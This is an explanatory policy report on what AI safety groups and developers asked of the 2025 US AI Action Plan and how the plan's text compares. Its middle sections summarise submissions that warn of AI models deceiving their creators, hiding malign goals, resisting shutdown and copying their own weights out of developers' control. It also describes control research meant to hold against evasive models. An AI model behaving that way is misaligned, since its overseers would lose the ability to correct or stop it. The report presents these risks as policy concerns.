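# What AI safety organizations asked of the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and what the plan adopted

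## The request for comments, the answers and the plan

The second Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The 23-page plan lists about a hundred things federal agencies should do to keep the United States ahead of its competitors in AI, from speeding up permits for data centers to testing whether an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon.

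In February 2025, the administration asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 replies. Respondents included companies that develop advanced AI and AI safety organizations, which are nonprofits that work to reduce the risk of severe harm from it. The safety organizations wanted research into how AI models work, government tests of the most capable models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and better protection of AI laboratories and chips. Some also wanted legal duties for developers. Many argued for safety measures on grounds the government already accepted, such as national security or competitiveness.

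Several of these ideas appear in the plan. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists laboratory security and research into the workings of AI models among the requests that "made the cut". But the plan may have adopted a request in a much weaker form than its sender intended, or for a different purpose. Finding out requires comparing the proposals with the plan's exact words and knowing what kind of document the plan is.

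### The order and the request

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order is a binding instruction from the president to federal agencies. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The new order committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. The three also had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted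 with the new policy, as far as the law allowed.

The AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, was established in 2023 during the Biden administration. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. Commenters writing in February and March therefore refer to the AI Safety Institute, while the plan refers to the same office as CAISI.

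On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the work on the plan, issued a request for information (RFI) through a coordination office at the National Science Foundation. An RFI is a notice in which an agency invites public comment without binding itself to answer or adopt any of it. Under the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), any person or institution could voluntarily send one response, of at most 15 pages in 12-point type or larger, by March 15. Respondents bore their own costs, and OSTP undertook only to take the comments "into consideration".

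Every response also had to include a statement that the government could reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution". The plan's 30 footnotes cite statutes, executive orders, a few agency publications and a speech by Vice President JD Vance, but no comments. A reader can establish that a passage of the plan matches a proposal, but cannot tell from the plan whether the passage came from that proposal, from another commenter with the same idea, or from somebody inside the government.

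The notice named about twenty topics on which OSTP wanted concrete suggestions. Chips, data centers, energy, open-source development, the workforce, intellectual property and procurement were among them. So were several subjects that safety organizations work on:

- the explainability and assurance of AI model outputs
- cybersecurity, and security against attacks on AI models
- risks, regulation and governance
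- technical and safety standards
- national security and defense
- export controls

An organization worried about AI risk could thus stay within the government's own list. But the notice said the plan was meant to sustain American dominance and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private AI companies, and it criticized Biden's order for imposing such requirements. Anyone who proposed a mandate, meaning a legal duty on AI developers, was therefore arguing against the plan's stated aim, while proposals for government research, spending or testing did not conflict with it.

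The list of topics in the request for comments was a poor guide to what the plan covered. The plan has a heading for biosecurity, which was not on the list, and does not mention copyright even though the list included intellectual property.

### Who answered

OSTP published the responses on April 24, 2025. NITRD, the coordination office that collected them, lists 10,068, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. The White House's accompanying announcement, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan*, gives the comment period as seven weeks, but the published notice allowed a little over five.

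Most of the responses had little to do with AI safety. The most detailed breakdown is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), for which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract and sort the recommendations. Individuals sent 9,313 of the responses, about 93%, and around 40% of them gave no name or an obvious pseudonym. IFP judged more than 90% of the individual comments to be extremely short, negative in tone and without substance. About 95% of the individual comments concerned AI and copyright, often the effect on artists.

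Excluding submissions from individuals leaves 755 responses. Analysts at the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also counted about 755, from companies, nonprofits, state and local bodies, professional and scientific associations, and academics. IFP counted 721 submissions from organizations, which it considered the most likely to contain substantive ideas. Borderline cases, such as academics who wrote on their own behalf, may explain the difference of 34. By either count, the responses likely to contain policy proposals make up about a fourteenth of the total.

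IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations and gave each one or more of 20 topic labels. Some of the counts:

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

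The number of security recommendations and the number of organizations that replied are both 721 by coincidence. A recommendation can have several labels, so adding up the rows would count some recommendations more than once. The figures depend on an AI system's reading of thousands of documents, so small differences between topics mean little.

The requests under "evidence of risks" include standardized risk tests, compulsory testing by developers or outside auditors, incident reporting, research on explaining how models work, and full funding for an expert body such as the AI Safety Institute. Those under "security" include research on protecting model weights, safeguard standards for AI laboratories, and mandatory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Concerns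 of this kind were common among the recommendations that IFP extracted, though they barely appeared in the full set of comments.

IFP found that think tanks leaned toward security and export controls. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, leaned toward infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and tended to avoid the topic of evidence of risks. The Commerce Department was named most often to carry out the recommendations, in about 12% of them. NIST and the AI Safety Institute together accounted for about 8% of the recommendations that named an agency or office, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, accounted for about 1%.

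The number of comments on a subject had little influence on the plan. Close to nine thousand people wrote about copyright, which the plan does not address. It also omits a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, both of which the IAPP found to be common requests among organizations. CSET lists immigration as another omission, though Google and many others had called it important for keeping skilled researchers in the country. All of these subjects were contentious, and most would have required action by Congress.

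### What kind of document the plan is

The 180 days ended on July 22, and the White House published the plan the next day. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also serving as national security adviser.

The plan has three pillars. The first, on speeding up innovation, has 15 headings; the second, on infrastructure, has 8; and the third, on diplomacy and security abroad, has 7. Each heading is followed by at least a paragraph of reasoning and then a bulleted list of "Recommended Policy Actions". The White House's press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), puts the number of actions at "over 90". There are 103 bullets, with 58 in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. *The AI Action Plan*, an analysis by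 the policy institute American Action Forum, gives the same total. One bullet, on building tests for national security risks, appears word for word under two headings, so there are 102 distinct actions.

Seven of the 30 headings, with 20 of the bullets, hold most of what matters to the safety organizations' requests. Three are in the innovation pillar:

- Interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings. Control means keeping AI systems under human control, and robustness means that they withstand attacks.
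- Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves.
- The protection of AI companies' technology from hackers, insiders and other security threats.

The infrastructure pillar adds high-security data centers for the military and the intelligence agencies. The other three headings are in the diplomacy and security pillar. One covers enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, including location verification, which uses technical means to confirm which country a chip is in. Another covers government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The last covers biosecurity, mostly synthesis screening, which means checking synthetic DNA and RNA orders for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers.

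Most bullets name the agencies that should act, and many name one to lead. None includes a funding amount or a completion date, so the choice of verb is often the best available sign of how firmly the drafters meant an item. Institutions that receive federal research funding are to face a requirement on DNA synthesis, for example, while the Commerce Department and others are only to "explore" location verification.

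The plan has no legal force. The IAPP calls it an advisory document without direct authority over what the government does, and CSET notes that it contains only proposals, limited to tools the federal government already has. The press release, however, describes the actions as ones the administration "will take in the coming weeks and months". Whitford (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, found that the plan departed from Trump's first term, when AI policy came in executive orders with firm deadlines, and that it lacked comprehensive accountability measures.

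Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the plan's release, and these bind federal agencies. One restricts government purchases of language models to those that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, another eases federal permitting for data centers, and the third creates a program to promote exports of American AI technology. The procurement order is much more specific than the plan, which has only one bullet on the subject, about updating federal guidelines, with no agency and no date. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt compliance procedures, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. None of the three orders was about interpretability research, tests of frontier models or synthesis screening,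 on which the administration issued only recommendations that day.

The American Action Forum argued that the plan's meaningful steps would be unenforceable unless Congress acted. This is right in the sense that no court or company can force an agency to follow a recommendation. But agencies can act on many of the recommendations with their existing powers and budgets, and to a large extent they did. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited all 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It found a completed public output for 7, partial implementation for 54 and work in progress on 9. For the other 33, it could verify nothing from public sources.

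The audit's standard for "completed" is modest, since most of the evidence consists of guidance documents, requests for information, solicitations and program announcements. Departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that needed construction, new money from Congress, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. The 33 unverifiable items are hard to interpret because some may be classified or unannounced, and others may never have started.

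### How to grade a proposal against the plan

Comparing a proposal with the plan's text can have four results. The requests in the examples come from IFP's summary of the comments.

| Grade | Meaning | Request | Counterpart in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | The same action on the same target, at least as strong | Defense research on making AI models more robust and explainable | A program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA |
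| Weakened | A softer or vaguer instrument | Develop and implement location features for chips to enforce export controls | "Explore" the use of such features |
| Redirected | The same instrument aimed at another target | Security standards for frontier AI laboratories | Security standards for data centers that handle sensitive government work |
| Absent | No counterpart | Rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent large-scale AI computing | None |

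Each grade applies to a specific proposal rather than a subject. If two organizations both asked for a DARPA program but only one named a budget, that one got less of what it asked for, because the plan gives no dollar amounts.

The request for laboratory security standards is one of the cases open to argument. One could say it was weakened as well as redirected, because the plan also has agencies work with AI developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. It is counted here as redirected because the commenters wanted standards, and the plan does contain new security standards, but for buildings other than laboratories.

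Some commenters asked the government to make security red-teaming compulsory for advanced AI systems. The plan has CAISI evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, which places no duty on anyone. Calling this a weakened mandate would wrongly imply that the plan contains some legal obligation. It makes more sense to split such requests, grading the call for tests separately and counting the duty on developers as absent.

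All four grades describe the text of July 2025, so they don't show whether an adopted item later stalled or an absent one was taken up by another route. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after a year of large advances in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities, but that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered from" the plan. By then Trump had signed more executive orders on AI, including "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" on June 2, 2026. That order appears on the White House web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, which still presents the 2025 plan as the administration's strategy.

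## How safety organizations and developers presented their proposals

Commenters could borrow language from Executive Order 14179, which set out human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the goals that American dominance in AI should serve. The order also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A safety organization could present its proposals as ways to reach those goals, or it could describe the dangers of AI in its usual terms and hope that officials would agree.

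Before the March deadline, a writer on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on reducing risks from AI, suggested that commenters try framing their safety concerns to fit the administration's priorities of American leadership and competitiveness. The writer thought an administration intent on less oversight might not be receptive to safety proposals, but responding still seemed worthwhile because it took little effort, especially if commenters could use this framing. The post may not have influenced anyone, since an organization with policy staff could have reached the same conclusion from the order.

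The submissions differ mainly in the danger they describe. Some are about foreign rivals and terrorists getting hold of powerful AI, and others are about AI systems escaping human control.

### Safety proposals in the administration's terms

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went furthest in adapting its language. In its best-known publication, a 2023 open letter, the nonprofit called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. Its submission, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), by Van Beek, begins with the heading "Protect the presidency from power loss". FLI argues that companies are trying to build superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than people, and that a system that can improve or copy itself might become impossible to control. In FLI's view, a president who cannot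 control such a system, or who faces a rival empowered by one, loses executive power. FLI therefore asked for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control and for compulsory off-switches in all advanced AI.

FLI chose most of its other arguments to appeal to conservative readers. It put its proposed ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion under a heading about keeping AI free from ideological agendas. It asked OSTP to work closely with the White House Faith Office and religious communities, noting that about 75% of Americans identify with a traditional religious faith. It called the open release of the most powerful models a "free giveaway" that could arm America's adversaries. Its proposed whistleblower program, for people who see signs that a company is losing control of its AI, would also take reports of ideological bias. Some of the proposals are only weakly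 connected to the themes FLI attached to them. For example, it listed antitrust enforcement against large technology companies under protecting the presidency, arguing that a concentrated market makes a loss of power to an AI more likely.

The institute also tailored its introduction to these readers. Van Beek mentioned that Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump, had funded FLI's first research grants and was still an external adviser. Van Beek had also spent 20 years as a senior adviser to John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader.

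The proposals had changed much less than the language. In April, FLI's policy director told AI researchers what a serious plan should contain. The list in Brakel (2025), *The White House AI Action Plan*, includes a moratorium on self-replication and self-improvement, a shutdown mechanism for all models, action on superhuman manipulation, chip controls, incident reporting and labor market monitoring. All of these have counterparts in the submission. The talk doesn't mention religious liberty, ideological bias or threats to presidential power, so FLI probably made those arguments to appeal to the White House, not because its own concerns had changed.

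The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adjusted its framing by grouping its proposals to OSTP under three headings borrowed from security policy: nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. In 2023, its parent organization, the Center for AI Safety, had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Action Fund's summary, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, describes nonproliferation as keeping advanced chips away from rogue actors. It describes deterrence as discouraging rival countries from "destabilizing AI projects", with the help of better intelligence and offensive cyber capabilities. Competitiveness covers domestic chip production, easier immigration for AI researchers, and secure supplies of drones and robots.

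The Action Fund took this framing from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a recent paper by the center's founder, Dan Hendrycks, with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang. The framing affects which dangers appear in the summary, which presents rival states and rogue actors as the threats and does not mention an AI system turning on its own developers. A familiar safety proposal, that developers of frontier models should report more to the government, is listed under deterrence.

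Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a Washington advocacy group, grouped its 26 recommendations under the order's three goals, with nine on national security, eight on human flourishing and nine on economic competitiveness. The document is written in ordinary policy prose, names an agency for most of its requests, and seems meant for the officials who would have to carry them out. Much of it concerns subjects that safety organizations rarely discuss, such as drug discovery, battery chemistry and scams against the elderly. The main danger it describes is terrorists using AI to start a pandemic or attack the power grid. It mentions loss of control only in part of one sentence in the introduction, about keeping powerful systems reliable and "under human control".

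The group put some traditional safety proposals in its section on competitiveness. It argued that businesses will fully adopt AI only when it can reliably avoid major errors, that China is working seriously on the problem, and that the United States must therefore lead in reliability. It used this argument to support a well-funded AI Safety Institute, a system for reporting AI incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. The argument gives a government focused on growth a reason to pay for safety research. It is a weaker reason to protect whistleblowers, because an employee's warning can be very important even if it doesn't help American companies sell AI.

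The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, made a similar argument about trust. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed that the plan build trust in American AI, deny adversaries access to advanced computing, and prepare the government for changes in what AI can do. It also suggested that the government focus on specialized skills "rather than headcount", which suited an administration that was cutting federal jobs.

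Concern about loss of control is still there, in a table of research priorities under the heading of security and assurance. The table includes:

- harmful collective behavior among AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own
- evaluations for deception and persuasion
- ways to prevent "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere its developers do not control

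A specialist would recognize these as safety research, but an official who reads only the executive summary would see concerns about economic disruption and attacks by foreign adversaries.

The Institute for Progress (2025), the think tank that later sorted the comments, focuses mainly on innovation policy, so it had less need to reframe its proposals. It argued that companies were improving AI's capabilities much faster than its robustness, interpretability and security because they were focused on finding commercial uses. It wanted the government to make up the difference, for the sake of both trade and defense. Foreign customers would prefer American models if those were more reliable, and the armed forces could not deploy AI quickly while its behavior in new situations remained unpredictable. The institute also described a market failure in laboratory security. Developers are racing one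 another, so a company that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind. The institute thus accepted that competition can make AI less secure, but it proposed to fix the problem without slowing any developer down.

### Submissions that kept loss of control in view

Other groups changed their language less. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) begins by strongly agreeing with a White House statement that good policy can make the United States the leader in AI. It then discusses AI models that deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down. It quotes a former OpenAI researcher on failures that "could look more like a robot rebellion", and warns that a total loss of control could kill millions of people.

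The center reframed its main request mainly by naming it, calling for "national security audits" of advanced AI by third parties. Its press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), shows that it wanted the audits to be compulsory. Outside audits for dangerous behavior are a standard safety proposal, but the name gave the security agencies a stake in them. The center still stated its fears plainly in the text.

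METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, did even less to adapt. It did not use the language of dominance, and it evidently expected its readers to follow a technical argument. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) asks the government to plan around three developments: AI systems are getting better at long tasks; they are getting better at AI research, which could create a destabilizing feedback loop; and they will plausibly acquire unintended or malign goals, hide them, and resist attempts to remove them.

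METR's requests were more cautious than its diagnosis might suggest. It wanted the government to work with companies on security and to lead in setting standards for when developers should measure dangerous capabilities. It asked the administration only to "prepare and consider" mandatory reporting and outside oversight, as circumstances warranted. An organization could in this way be frank about the risk without clashing with an administration that disliked mandates.

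The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for longer than almost anyone, told OSTP that AI poses existential risks to humanity. In the summary of its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, it also appealed to readers who disagreed, saying that its recommendations would improve American policy whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction. The recommendations covered government capacity, technological leadership, coordination with China, and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

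The institute is usually blunter. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), calls the likelihood of human extinction on the current path unacceptably high. It reaches the same conclusion about every other scenario it considers except the one in which countries build an "off switch" and can halt dangerous AI development. The submission's support for American technological leadership therefore looks like a concession to its readers. A country leading in AI could use its position to bring about a halt, but MIRI does not normally treat leadership as a goal in itself.

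ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, used the executive order's own goals to argue against the race that the administration wanted to win. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) distinguished narrow AI systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI capable of any intellectual task a person can do. It considered narrow systems, built as tools for jobs such as cancer research, compatible with the order. AGI, it warned, might be only two to four years away, and no one knows how to understand it or make it loyal. ControlAI compared building AGI to building the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and argued that rushing ahead would serve none of the order's three goals because "we will all be dead".

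ControlAI's main remedy was a regulator that would license frontier developers. It closed with a personal appeal to Trump, proposing that he negotiate "the biggest deal in human history", under which other countries would accept American standards for AI risk and pay their fair share of the cost. It also mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize. ControlAI flattered Trump in this appeal without softening its earlier warning.

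Some individuals also wrote about loss of control. Davis (2025) considered many worries about misinformation and the misuse of existing AI overblown, but saw a serious risk that humans might lose control of machines that can do everything people can do and more. Most of the reframed submissions have the opposite emphasis.

### The developers

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, organized its proposals around national security and American prosperity. It told the administration that powerful AI would arrive "during this Administration", perhaps as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on complex tasks for days or weeks, use a computer as a person does, and control laboratory equipment and robots. It compared such a system to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If the forecast was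 right, Trump would have to deal with the technology during his own term, and the government should treat it as a critical national asset.

Anthropic's submission begins and ends with American dominance. In it, Anthropic credits Trump's first term with starting the restrictions on chip exports and says only that they were "subsequently enhanced", without attributing this to the Biden administration. In the half on security, Anthropic asks for government tests of powerful models, stronger export controls and better protection for laboratories. The half on prosperity includes requests for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, AI tools throughout the federal government, and closer monitoring of AI's economic effects. More power and government customers would also have helped Anthropic's business.

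Anthropic's proposal kept some of the company's usual arguments. The company reported that its newest model had made worrying progress at tasks relevant to biological weapons. It argued that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. But nearly all the harm it described involved people or governments stealing or misusing AI.

When a bot reposted Anthropic's summary of its recommendations on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing AI risk, one commenter complained that it was all about misuse and beating China. The commenter wanted the company to admit that things could go wrong by accident, even without misuse, and wrote that if AI were a car, it would need seatbelts and maybe a speed limit. Preventing such accidents would require changing what companies build, because testing finished models would not be enough.

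Anthropic's full submission contains one partial exception. Its requests on laboratory security include a government study of what might be needed to ensure "sufficient control over" highly agentic models. That wording could cover a model that misbehaves without anyone's encouragement. But this is one study in a ten-page document, so the commenter's description of the overall emphasis is fair. Anthropic's reason for this emphasis is less clear. It may have thought misuse was the more urgent problem, or the one this administration was more likely to act on.

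OpenAI (2025) made freedom the theme of its submission. It quotes Trump and Vance on the first page and contrasts "democratic AI", led by the United States, with the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party. It presents inventions from the wheel to the smartphone as successive gains in human freedom, with AGI as the next. OpenAI says people should have "freedom of intelligence", meaning access to the benefits of AGI without interference from autocratic governments or from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". In the version it wrote for the public, OpenAI replaced "AGI" in this passage with "AI as it advances".

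OpenAI's central request was federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state law. It argued that states could enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden of compliance would help China. It counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. It proposed that companies voluntarily share information with the federal government and take part in tests, in return for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that AI can worsen cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but its proposal let companies choose whether to join the federal effort to address them. Most of these ideas came from an economic blueprint OpenAI had published in January.

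Brakel, FLI's policy director, objected to this kind of lobbying, accusing the large developers of distracting officials with minor issues, such as training for engineers who install data center ventilation, and of treating any government action as surrender to China. Brakel considered complaints about a "fragmented regulatory environment" a coded attack on state laws, and wanted researchers at the companies to demand that their employers' lobbying match their public warnings about massive risks.

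FLI itself had just warned the White House about arming adversaries and promised to preserve American dominance. But OpenAI used the rivalry with China as a reason to remove rules, while FLI used it as a reason to restrict the release of powerful models. Using the same language could get both of them officials' attention, but officials still had to choose between their policies.

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by AI companies. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *FMF Response* (2025) is drier in style than either of these developers' proposals. It describes the science of AI security and safety as still young, and asks for investment in measurement, risk management and expertise. It argues that government should be involved because officials have knowledge of weapons threats that companies lack. It also recommends voluntary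 tests before and after a model's release, and cooperation with foreign institutes that evaluate AI.

The forum appealed directly to its audience once, by citing Trump's 2019 executive order on AI in support of international standards. Otherwise it kept to its usual subject, the risks of advanced cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That subject already fit the administration's interest in national security. The forum left out AI systems that resist human control, a major concern for some safety researchers and one on which six competing companies might have struggled to agree.

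Several commenters were also open to changing the AI Safety Institute, which was awkward to defend because of its name and its origins under Biden. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve it, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was willing to have it restructured, moved or replaced as long as its functions survived. ControlAI wanted to rename it the AI Security Institute and give it far more power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggested that it might concentrate on enforcing export controls, which would have removed much of its original purpose.

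### What a study of all the comments missed

The broadest attempt to describe these positions came from Harvard Kennedy School in June 2025. For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the 10,068 published responses. The model discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. It gave most of the remaining 9,583 a primary and a secondary label from a list of six "worldviews". The instructions defined each worldview and listed typical phrases:

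| Worldview | Main concern | Some of the listed phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, innovation and deregulation | "maintain global dominance", "compete with China" |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness, accountability and transparency | "bias mitigation", "human oversight" |
| Open AI innovator | Open-source models and shared data | "open weights", "democratize" |
| Safety advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks | "existential harm", "AI alignment" |
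| Public interest AI | Public welfare, inclusion and civil liberties | "consent", "data justice" |
| National security hawk | AI as a strategic asset | "export controls", "adversary" |

The researchers also read 45 submissions themselves. They concluded that the technology industry favored American leadership and light regulation and largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. They also counted Intel among the safety advocates, mostly because it proposed security features in hardware.

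This finding is plausible for the companies, but the method is poorly suited to counting safety arguments. The model was instructed to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it emphasized American AI leadership in the context of international competition, strategic advantage or national interest. Many safety organizations had chosen to write this way, so a proposal to test AI for dangerous behavior could count as hawkish because its author had justified it by the need to stay ahead of China. The instructions also allowed the model to label such comments "Responsible AI" only if they clearly focused on fairness or ethics, and discussing risk governance was not enough.

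The study thus probably undercounted reframed safety arguments, by an unknown amount. The researchers also instructed the model to look past key phrases to a commenter's underlying priorities, and the second label allowed a submission to be classed as both hawkish and concerned with safety. Carvão and colleagues discuss Anthropic under both headings. But a submission about dominance, adversaries and export controls could easily have received two other labels, leaving none for safety. In an early trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on only about 85% of worldviews, compared with about 99% of institution types. The researchers then refined the instructions, partly to separate national security hawks from neighboring categories.

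The sample the researchers read themselves did little to correct for this. It included 11 academic bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks, but only one covered here, the Center for AI Policy. It did not include FLI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund or Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvão and colleagues also wrote that civil society groups "reject national security as a dominant paradigm for AI governance". This is true of the civil liberties organizations they quote, but several safety nonprofits built their submissions around national security.

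Even the study's quotations need checking against the submissions. The study quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that such a theft could "significantly harm" it.

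## Research funding for interpretability, control and robustness

Research funding was one of the easier requests to make of this administration because it imposes no duty on companies and OSTP had invited comments on topics including the explainability and assurance of AI outputs. The plan covers the subject under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", and the government has since built a program on it. The amount of funding for the program is much less clear.

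### The research and the case for public money

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. Developers can inspect every weight in their own models, but there are billions of weights, and nobody can simply read the reasons for a particular output from them. Control researchers work on restricting what a model can access, monitoring its actions, and stopping it when it does something it shouldn't. In AI safety, "control" often refers more narrowly to safeguards that would still work if the model were trying to get around them. Adversarial robustness research deals with attacks such as deceptive inputs and corrupted training data.

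IFP argued in its submission that the government should fund AI research even though companies around the world already spend trillions of dollars on AI. Companies concentrate on commercial uses, it said, and the government should care about which research gets done as well as how much money goes into the field. It cited clean energy, the early internet and the Human Genome Project as cases in which public money had steered a technology. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made a similar argument about military needs in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers. It wrote that problems specific to national security get too little attention because they "lack immediate commercial payoff".

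This argument is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Businesses want AI that doesn't make expensive mistakes, so developers have a reason to pay for reliability themselves. Some private money also goes into interpretability, and at least one startup, Goodfire, specializes in it. Companies have less reason to pay for methods that would help their competitors just as much, expose flaws in their own products, or matter only in combat. IFP gave no figure for what companies spend on these fields, so the size of the funding gap is hard to judge.

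### What commenters asked for

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, published a memo on the subject before the plan came out. According to a summary by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, the federation made three requests:

- OSTP and the National Science Foundation (NSF) should set priorities for research on AI assurance and security. They should write these into the AI Action Plan, guidance for federal agencies, and the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, an OSTP document that guides federal spending on AI research.
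- Agencies should form a research consortium with AI companies and universities, and pay for the work with fast grants and prizes. Congress should support this with expedited funding.
- NSF should create an AI Frontier Science Fellowship for early-career researchers, who would also help to run the fast grants.

Much of the federation's request was about getting money to researchers sooner and ensuring that NSF had enough technically trained people to distribute it.

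Other commenters recommended using funding at DARPA and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, to make AI models and hardware more robust, reliable, explainable and secure. IFP's analysis of the comments listed these recommendations separately from calls for interpretability research programs that did not specify those agencies. IFP did not publish the number of recommendations in each group, so it is unclear whether many organizations made these requests or only a few.

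IFP's own proposal was the most ambitious. It called for a "grand challenge" for interpretability, on the model of the Human Genome Project, to map how AI models process information. Defense agencies could coordinate it, because the armed forces need reliable models and want to understand what adversaries' systems can do. These agencies would first specify the kinds of explanation they wanted from a model. The government would then offer prizes for new techniques and commit in advance to buying tools that met its criteria. This commitment would address the missing commercial payoff by giving companies a customer before they had a product. IFP did not say how much this should cost.

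Some interpretability researchers wrote to OSTP themselves. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) took the administration's language further than most safety organizations did. They compared interpretability to biochemistry, arguing that the leading drug companies succeed because they understand genes and chemistry, and that the leading AI companies will be those that understand what their models have learned. They compared today's developers to AOL, which once controlled internet access for millions of people and then lost out to companies that made the web understandable. As a more concrete example, they cited researchers who had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing system, and taught them to top chess grandmasters.

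Bau and colleagues complained mainly about access rather than money. Outside researchers can study a model's internal calculations only if its developer lets them, and most American developers do not. Bau and colleagues wrote that research on how "reasoning" models work had therefore concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with public weights, although OpenAI had built such models first and had better ones. Their solution was the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. Researchers send it code that runs beside a model on secure computers, so they can examine the calculations while the developer keeps the weights.

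The researchers asked for sustained funding for projects like Bau's through DARPA, NSF and the Department of Energy. They also asked for computing reserved for interpretability research and a NIST working group to write standards on access to models' internals. Two of the four named authors worked at Goodfire and Transluce, which build interpretability tools, and Bau's project was the leading candidate for the funding. The proposal therefore served their interests as well as supporting their argument, though the point about access doesn't depend on who would get the grants.

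Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and two other Stanford centers argued more broadly in a joint submission that the United States needed continued public investment to stay ahead of China. They listed robustness and interpretability among the kinds of research this investment supports.

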